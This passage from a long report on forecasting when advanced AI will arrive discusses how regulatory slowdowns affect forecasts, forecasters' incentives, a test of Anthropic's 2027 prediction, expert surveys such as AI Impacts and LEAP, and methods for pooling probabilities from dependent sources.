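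A limit on loss could last longer, but companies might get around it. Loss doesn't measure gains from training after pretraining, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that later training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. Companies could also game the measure by making a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Larsen and colleagues still support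 the proposal because auditors could catch the worst cheating and companies could improve the standard over time.

### Putting a slowdown into the forecast

Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, assume no deliberate slowdown. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 on that assumption, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is

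0.8 × 50% = 40%

This is correct if a slowdown is equally likely whether or not AI is close to the milestone. But alarming progress is one of the things most likely to provoke a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would happen in 35% of the cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive by 2030, and in 5% of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 20%, but the chance of the milestone arriving by 2030 falls to 0.65 × 50%, or 32.5%.

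A forecaster can also give each year its own chance of a lasting halt. The table shows the chance that no halt has happened yet.

| Yearly chance of a halt | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

The risk of a halt therefore matters much less to a forecast for 2027 than to one for the 2040s. The timing of the milestone within the forecast period also matters, since a halt in 2030 can't prevent something that happened in 2027. If the 50% chance is spread evenly over four years, and each year begins with a 5% chance of a halt, the milestone has a 44% chance of arriving. Forecasters have no historical record from which to estimate the yearly chance of a halt.

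Most current proposals would delay AI rather than halt it, and companies could later make up some of the lost time. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a limit covers training runs but not research, companies will build up better algorithms that they can use as soon as the limit ends. Suppose compute for the largest run normally grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. After a one-year freeze on larger runs, developers would have the 3× from algorithms but not the 5× from compute. They would be about seven months behind the old trend if they had also stopped adding chips, but could catch up almost at once if they had kept adding them.

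Other forecasters include the risk of a slowdown in one overall estimate. Readers can use that estimate directly, but two people may then give different dates only because one expects regulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. That seems better, because it separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about politics, and governments can see what their own decisions might change.

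A binding slowdown still looks unlikely in the first half of 2027, because the proposals need either a new law or agreement among rivals. Over five or ten years, the risk of a slowdown is too large to leave out of a forecast.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders know more about AI progress than almost anyone else, and they often benefit when others believe timelines are short. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, and talented people want to join it. Warnings about imminent AI can also build support for rules that are easier for established companies to follow than for newcomers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. That motive doesn't fully explain the plan, because losing six weeks is a real disadvantage in such a close race.

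Critics have incentives too. Someone known for dismissing AGI would lose standing if it arrived, and a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits when officials think AGI is decades away. Safety groups get more attention and money when the danger seems near. The AI Futures Project publishes short timelines and campaigns for a slowdown, and Larsen and colleagues cite the group's own timelines as a reason to slow down urgently. This doesn't show bias, because people who expect powerful AI soon have good reason to want a slowdown. But evidence for later dates would weaken the group's case, so outsiders should check how it treats such evidence.

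Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations they make predictions about. But independent forecasters usually have less access to those organizations' internal information. METR got unusual access to Anthropic's data by letting the company remove non-public information from the published report, though METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed.

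Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues say that compute-based models increasingly shape investment in AI, so a model that predicts AGI in 2030 may help companies raise the money to build it by then. Warnings can have the opposite effect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. If the group's forecasts persuade governments to pace AI, the predicted event will come later, and the forecasts will look wrong even if they were right about what would have happened otherwise.

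### Testing Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Amodei had described millions of copies of such an AI running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt turned Anthropic's prediction into a testable claim in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, most remote research in other sciences, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic had meant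 roughly 50%.

Greenblatt also wanted earlier signs of who was right. He rejected the share of code written by AI as a sign, because Anthropic's staff had reported speedups of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of their code. Instead, he compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require |
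|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

His main reason for doubt was METR's time-horizon trend, which implied a 50% horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. Progress has been faster. By May, METR was already warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Greenblatt expected AI to make research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, whereas Cotra roughly guesses that it already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Her estimate is shaky and covers more than engineering, but it is closer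 to the schedule in the table than to Greenblatt's expectation.

As of early December 2026, the prediction is unresolved. InfoQ reports that Amodei thinks AI can't yet improve itself without people but may be able to soon. Powerful AI therefore doesn't exist yet by Greenblatt's definition, and the "late 2026" part of Anthropic's window is almost over. If the AI Futures Project is right that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, the chance of powerful AI by July 2027 is probably well over 6% but below 50%.

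If the prediction succeeds, that will be stronger evidence than if it fails. Success would be about eight times as likely under Anthropic's assumed probability of 50% as under Greenblatt's 6%. Failure would be less than twice as likely under Greenblatt's probability as under Anthropic's, so one miss wouldn't show that the company forecasts badly.

Anthropic's delay makes the prediction harder to test. If pretraining starts in January and takes three or four months, it will end in April or May, leaving little time before July for the later stages of training. Another company could still build powerful AI first, since the prediction wasn't only about Anthropic's models. If powerful AI arrives in August 2027, Anthropic could reasonably blame its six-week delay for the miss, but the delay wouldn't explain an arrival in 2028.

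## Surveys of AI researchers, safety experts and forecasters

Surveys gather views from a much wider group than company leaders and campaigners, who have reasons to prefer some timelines over others. This group includes thousands of researchers with no public position to defend. However, few of those researchers have thought hard about forecasting, and a small change in a question can move their answers by decades.

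### Who answers the largest surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and received 2,778 responses (15%). For the 2022 round, they wrote to half of the authors at two of those conferences, and 738 people (17%) took part.

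A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about AI risk couldn't easily tell that the survey would cover it. The team also offered each participant $50, because payment had brought in many more responses in a pilot. For comparison, Grace notes that O'Donovan and colleagues got a 4% response rate in a somewhat larger survey of AI researchers in 2025.

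Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry and those with more than a thousand citations were less likely to respond, but most such traits had no clear link to the dates people gave. The main exception was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others did. This group was slightly underrepresented, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier date. The team could compare only traits it could look up, so non-respondents may still differ in their opinions.

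The 2023 results appear to be the newest available. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts hadn't posted them on its blog by May 2026. The dates below therefore come from people who answered in October 2023, almost a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

### What the researchers predicted

The survey has one question about machines surpassing people at every task (HLMI) and another about machines surpassing people in every occupation (full automation of labor). Both exclude work that by its nature requires a human, such as serving on a jury.

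Both also concern feasibility rather than adoption, a distinction sometimes missing from summaries. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but under the survey's definition it could happen while every person still had a job.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
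| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 it got 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Each answer consisted of three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail to the right, to each person's points. This shape suits a date that could be very late but can't be in the past. The team then averaged everyone's curves.

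A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyzed the data, gives the example of a respondent who saw a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors had little effect on the overall result, which hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

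The median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. The larger pool of conferences doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same dates as those from the added ones. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably changed many minds. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents expected most of those tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the contrast suggests that the HLMI date depends partly on respondents' general impression of how fast the field is moving.

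### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked each question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of years. The table shows the median answers given in 2023 about HLMI, from Adamczewski's analysis.

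| Asked for a date | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is there a 10% chance? | 5 years | Chance within 10 years? | 10% |
| When is there a 50% chance? | 20 years | Chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| When is there a 90% chance? | 50 years | Chance within 40 years? | 50% |

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said within 20 years, but those asked for its probability within 20 years typically said only 30%. After fitting and averaging the curves, the researchers found that HLMI reached a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years from 2023) in the group that named dates and by 2057 (34 years) in the group that gave probabilities.

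The wording caused this difference, since respondents were assigned at random and the two groups should otherwise hold the same views. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, in the same direction. Neither wording is obviously right, and the published date of 2047 combines the answers to both.

This 17-year gap is larger than the widely noticed 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because the team used the same mix of wordings both times. The slower group's forecast of 34 years is also slightly shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

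### Asking about tasks or jobs

The difference between the two milestones is far larger. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. On these definitions, full automation can't come later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet respondents put it more than sixty years later in all three published surveys.

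Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents expected full automation so much later than HLMI. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects wars or bans might give a later date for full automation. This can't explain much of the gap, though. On average, respondents gave HLMI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2051 and full automation only 20%. For disruption alone to turn 50% into 20%, respondents would have to see a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent full automation within 28 years.

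The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing and mathematics, followed by science. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest cases when they reached the question about full automation. People who answered the HLMI question had not been asked about specific jobs first, and the phrase "every task" may have made them picture a generally very capable machine.

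Respondents also dated solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help slightly later than HLMI. But a machine that does every task better than people must be able to do that too, so the word "occupation" doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. People seem to give later dates when they have a particular difficult achievement in mind.

If so, the 2047 date probably refers to something weaker than the literal definition, such as machines that do most tasks better than people. That would make it more relevant to AGI, which doesn't require success at everything. The 2116 date may be closer to what respondents would say if they took "every" literally. But some of them may also have considered unions, licensing and customers' preferences, despite being told to ignore adoption, and the data can't separate these explanations.

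For a third estimate, the team asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so extending the average pace probably gives too late a date. But AI could match people in most research areas and still fall short in a few that matter.

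Adamczewski found that other writers have reported the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date, which makes researchers' timelines look shorter and more settled than they are. He suggests a single forecast that combines both questions and pools the answers differently. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is better than reporting only the HLMI date of 2047, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers, and readers who see only that date won't know about the contradiction. The combined forecast also hides how much individuals disagree. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

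### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, instead puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts chosen as the kind of people policymakers might consult. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and a group of superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

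The experts also spend longer on their answers. In the first three rounds they took a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts, whereas Grace's team estimated that its whole survey took 16 minutes.

The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047. On the same condition, the experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave exactly the experts' answers would have an overall chance of 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057.

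The summary's main text requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a considerably harder standard.

The panel's date is later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This is surprising because HLMI, which includes physical work and allows no exceptions, should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, and the panel had two and a half more years of rapid progress to consider. Some of the difference may come from the requirement that most panelists agree, and some from wording effects like those in Grace's survey. The presence of economists and policy specialists on the panel doesn't seem to explain it, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between types of expert on the questions in the first three rounds.

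Individual forecasts also differ widely, even though the experts' and superforecasters' medians agree. In the first three rounds, about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Both groups have raised their estimates of AI's impact since 2025. The institute twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point.

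Members of the public expect slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. In the spring round, the median member of the public thought AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

### When a question is about the panel's opinion

In the first round of the survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario, as did *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. After readers objected, the institute changed both texts to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

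A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Take a panelist who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and who thinks 80% of colleagues will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

This panelist should answer 17%, although the chance of rapid progress is only 10%. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 17% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid, would give the same answer.

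Many panelists probably missed the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress. The original description may be roughly right for their answers, but nobody can tell which answers those are. The 23% figure shows at most that the experts didn't expect most of their colleagues to call progress rapid.

The institute had good reason to ask how the panel would vote, because votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened. A direct forecast of rapid progress couldn't be scored in that case. A better survey would ask panelists for both their own probability and the vote they expect.

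The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because panelists estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. But that event still depends on the panelists' opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will resist the label until 2040 should answer 2040, and the published results don't show how many panelists reasoned this way.

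### Safety researchers and company staff

People who work on AI safety have a reputation for short timelines, but no survey of their views appears to come close to Grace's in size or systematic sampling. The available evidence is either indirect or comes from a few individuals.

Grace thinks safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take her survey, since some wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. She estimates the maximum share of respondents who are safety researchers from a question about how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", which most safety researchers would presumably have chosen.

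Such a small group couldn't have produced the 2047 date. Even if all of these respondents had been certain that HLMI would arrive by then, the average chance among everyone else would still be 44% instead of 50%. This limits how far safety researchers could have distorted the result, but it doesn't show what they predicted. For the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the team reported a median of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. It didn't publish the same comparison for timing.

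Grace and colleagues cite timelines from two people they describe as AI safety experts: Cotra, whose median in 2022 was 2040, and Karnofsky, whose median in 2021 was 2060. Both were forecasting transformative AI, and their dates fall on either side of the 2047 date for HLMI. They are prominent partly because they write about timelines, so they may not be typical of the field. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, but that small study covered what would follow if AI sped up its own development. It is plausible that safety researchers as a group expect AGI much sooner than other AI researchers do, but these sources don't establish it.

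There is also little evidence about what AI company staff expect. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, while LEAP's median expert expects much slower progress. But a few leaders' views may not represent those of their employees. On LEAP's questions, experts who work in industry gave much the same forecasts as other experts.

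People at AI companies can see models and internal results that outsiders can't, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect little from AI rarely apply to work there, and employees hear every day from colleagues who expect a lot. Even a large survey of employees couldn't separate what they have learned on the job from the beliefs that brought them to the company.

### Does knowing about AI help people forecast it?

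AI researchers know which methods have worked and which problems have remained unsolved for years, which helps them judge whether a particular ability is two years away or ten. But the date of AGI also depends on investment, chip supply and politics, which few of them study. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and only 7.6% of them had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

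Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on researchers' forecasts of HLMI, but the region where they had studied as undergraduates made a difference of 11 years. This suggests that technical knowledge does not determine the forecasts. Culture, or the optimism of the people around them, seems to affect researchers' answers at least as much as experience does.

Superforecasters have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on questions that resolve within months or a few years, mostly about world politics, but few of them build AI systems. Their dates for AGI are similar to the experts' dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but both groups read the same news and study the same benchmark results, so they could share the same mistakes. On one hard programming test, the median LEAP expert predicted a top score of 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research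 Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% on one set of the test's problems after the survey closed.

Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't settle whose long-range forecast to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as people who expected it later.

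#### Shared errors and herding

A large sample helps only with errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each respondent's forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 2,778 forecasts makes the typical error more than fifty times smaller than one person's. If ρ is 0.25, averaging only halves the typical error, and adding more people makes almost no difference. The 2023 forecast could therefore be far from the truth despite its narrow confidence band, which reflects only how precisely the team measured researchers' opinions.

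Errors can be correlated because people copy one another or because they react to the same events. Simple copying doesn't fit the survey answers well. When asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% of respondents said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although their forecasts were spread over many decades. If they didn't know how much they disagreed, they couldn't have been following a consensus closely.

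Shared reactions to the same events are a bigger concern. Thousands of people saw ChatGPT within the same few months, and the median forecast moved 13 years earlier. That may have been the right response, but if they overreacted or underreacted, they probably did so together. Herding may also be stronger in groups the surveys cover poorly, such as a single company or a small research community whose members discuss timelines constantly.

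#### What the answers can support

Surveys give a good picture of what experts believe, which is enough to refute the common claims that serious researchers all dismiss early AGI or that the field agrees AGI is imminent. Against the first claim, respondents in 2023 on average gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Surveys that repeat identical questions also track shifts in opinion more reliably than any single survey predicts when AGI will arrive.

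The survey answers deserve modest weight as evidence about the date itself. A respondent's forecast can be no better than the reasons behind it, and many of those reasons are trends in compute and benchmark scores that forecasters can examine for themselves. A forecaster who starts from those trends and then moves towards the survey median may count some of the same evidence twice. Surveys add most when respondents know something the trends leave out, such as why a method that does well on tests keeps failing in practice. LEAP panelists' written explanations may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than their median date.

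## How the evidence is combined into one forecast

A forecaster has to combine estimates from history, compute, benchmarks, investment and surveys into one probability. Two forecasters can accept the same estimates and still reach very different probabilities, because they trust the sources to different degrees or disagree about whether one source repeats evidence already counted from another.

### The procedure

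Careful forecasters do something like the following, though few write down every step:

1. Choose one milestone, one date and one set of conditions.
2. Convert each source into a probability of that event.
3. Give each source a weight.
4. Pool the weighted probabilities.
5. Widen the result to allow for mistakes that the sources share.
6. State the result with its definition, conditions and range.

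Conversion alone can change a figure a great deal. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, but has a source about the Automated Coder. The source gives a 40% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 and a further 20% chance that it arrives in 2029 or 2030. The forecaster thinks AGI would follow before 2031 in 70% of the early cases and 20% of the later ones. The converted probability is

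0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 32%

Someone who skipped this step and entered 60% would nearly double the source's real contribution.

Forecasters choose weights by judgement, but they can make that judgement explicit. For a 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI asked each member of its team how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For forecasts based on judgement, such as those from prediction markets, it asked how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this problem. The team then scaled the answers into weights.

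Scaling the models' weights to add up to 100% can hide the chance that every model is wrong. If a forecaster gives three rival models chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of being right, there is a 40% chance that none of them is. After scaling, the weights become 50%, 33% and 17%, and the 40% disappears. The forecaster can keep it by giving "none of these" its own weight and a vague forecast that spreads probability over many decades.

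### Two ways to pool probabilities

The simplest method is a weighted average, which statisticians call linear pooling:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here each p is a source's probability and each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The forecaster takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds,

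pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃

and converts the result back with probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds, which is perhaps the easiest way to remember it.

Take an invented forecaster with three sources for the chance of AGI by some date:

| Source | Probability | Odds | Weight if unequal |
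|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | 60% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Expert survey | 15% | 0.176 | 30% |
| Historical prior | 10% | 0.111 | 20% |

With equal weights, the linear pool is (60 + 15 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 28%. The geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of 1.5 × 0.176 × 0.111, which is 0.309, or a probability of about 24%. With the unequal weights, the linear pool is 36.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 32%. In this case, changing the weights moves the forecast by about eight percentage points, and changing the method moves it by less than five.

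The methods differ much more when one source gives a very low probability. If the historical prior were 0.1% instead of 10%, the equally weighted average would fall only from 28% to 25%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 24% to 6%. At 0.01%, the average would still be 25%, while the logarithmic pool would be 3%. If any source gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, however little weight that source has.

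Whether that is a strength depends on why the sources disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and the two readings are equally likely, its overall chance of being true is 55%.

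Logarithmic pooling is correct in narrower circumstances. One is when two sources have independent evidence and each doubles the logarithm of the odds its evidence justifies, for example by reporting 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Averaging the logarithms then cancels this overconfidence exactly.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other is mistaken, 5.5% is the correct answer.

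Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is about whether a compute model describes roughly how AI progress works. If it does, its high probability is the one to use, so averaging the probabilities seems the better default for rival models. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense for combining forecasts from people who share a general picture, because a very low answer then probably reflects real knowledge.

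For many sets of forecasts, the choice of pooling method hardly matters. While updating Epoch's review, Atkinson fitted a curve to each person's forecast in a newly published group forecast of AGI and pooled the curves using the geometric mean of the odds. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and 59% by 2050, close to the group's own result from another method.

A forecaster can check how much the forecast depends on each source by leaving out one at a time. In the invented case with equal weights, the average is 35% without the survey and 37.5% without the historical prior, but only 12.5% without the capability trends. The 28% forecast therefore depends mostly on whether those trends are a good guide to AGI.

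### When sources repeat one another

Neither kind of average rewards agreement. If three sources all say 30%, both methods give 30%. Yet independent witnesses who agree ought to make us more confident than any one of them could. When two sources start from the same prior and see independent evidence, the correct rule is to multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once:

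combined odds = o₁ × o₂ ÷ prior odds

Suppose the prior is 12%, roughly what Laplace's rule gives for the next ten years, and two sources each raise it to 30% based on separate evidence. Combining them gives 57%, and a third independent source at 30% raises that to 81%. But if all three sources based their 30% on the same chart of training compute, the combined probability is still 30%, and a forecaster who treated them as independent would wrongly report 81%.

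The usual sources on AI timelines overlap heavily. Survey respondents have seen the same compute charts and benchmark results that modelers extrapolate. Investors read the experts and listen to the companies, and their money buys the compute that appears in next year's charts. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other and can't serve as independent confirmation.

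The same report describes surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent methods, and treats their shared move towards earlier dates as a strong signal. The methods use different procedures, but the people making the forecasts were all reacting to ChatGPT and its successors. The shared move is good evidence that something important happened in AI, but weaker evidence that any of the new dates is right.

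In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The formula for survey errors also applies here. Five equally good sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasts, since that would require knowing their errors, but 0.5 doesn't seem too high for people who read the same few reports.

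If the correlation between sources is completely unknown, there is a case for using one source and ignoring the rest. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a person who understands each source separately but not how the sources are related, and who wants the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states of the world and two available actions, the safest strategy uses a single source, so adding a second does not improve the guaranteed result. This strategy is too cautious for most forecasters, who know something about where their sources got their information.

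Some forecasters instead push a pooled probability further from 50%, which they call extremizing. This has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains part of the reason. When forecasters have different information, each is cautious about what they don't know, so their average is more cautious than their combined knowledge justifies. AGI forecasters mostly have the same information, so the argument for extremizing their forecasts is much weaker.

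A practical remedy is to group the sources by the evidence behind them and weight each group. If the invented forecaster found a second survey that also gave 15%, an equal average of all four sources would drop from 28% to 25%. If the respondents to both surveys had learned from the same news, the two surveys should share one weight, and the forecast would stay at 28%.

### Karnofsky's synthesis

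In 2021 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared several methods and drew one conclusion about transformative AI. The table lists the three methods that produced probabilities.

| Method | By 2036 | By the middle of the century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
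| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall judgement | More than 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two-thirds |

Karnofsky didn't publish weights or a formula, but his forecast gives a rough idea of how he weighted the three methods. An equal average gives about 13% by 2036 and 57% by 2100, and logarithmic pooling gives almost the same figures. His forecast of two-thirds by 2100 is higher than both, so he must have given the survey and the anchors more weight than the historical prior. Weights of 40% each for the survey and the anchors and 20% for the prior would give 64%.

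That fits the way Karnofsky used the historical work. He put the priors and the studies of economic growth under a separate heading about the burden of proof. He used them to judge whether a claim about transformative AI this century is so extraordinary that it needs overwhelming evidence, and concluded that it isn't. This is a reasonable way to use a historical prior, because a prior is a starting point for weighing the other evidence and shouldn't be counted as a separate forecast alongside it.

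The sources were less independent than they look in the table. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the technical reports itself, including the ones on anchors and priors. Outside specialists reviewed most of them, and some reviewers disagreed on significant points. The surveyed researchers were a separate group, but Karnofsky saw signs that they hadn't thought very hard about the question.

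Karnofsky also answered readers who would rather wait for a mature field of experts to reach a consensus. He argued that no such field existed, because the question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics and history without belonging to any of them. One could take decades to form, and transformative AI might come first. He saw publishing the argument as the best way to attract the experts who could refute it. These are good reasons to act on an uncertain forecast, but they don't make it more accurate. The skeptics were worried by the lack of outside criticism, and that lack is a reason to keep the range wide.

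### The AI Futures Project's forecast of August 2026

Lifland and colleagues combine their evidence inside a single computer model. The model projects effective compute, and the authors have to tell it how much an Automated Coder requires. Until August 2026 they had inferred this only from METR's time horizons. Since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, they added two more anchors:

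- **Coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extend its growth to the level an Automated Coder would provide.
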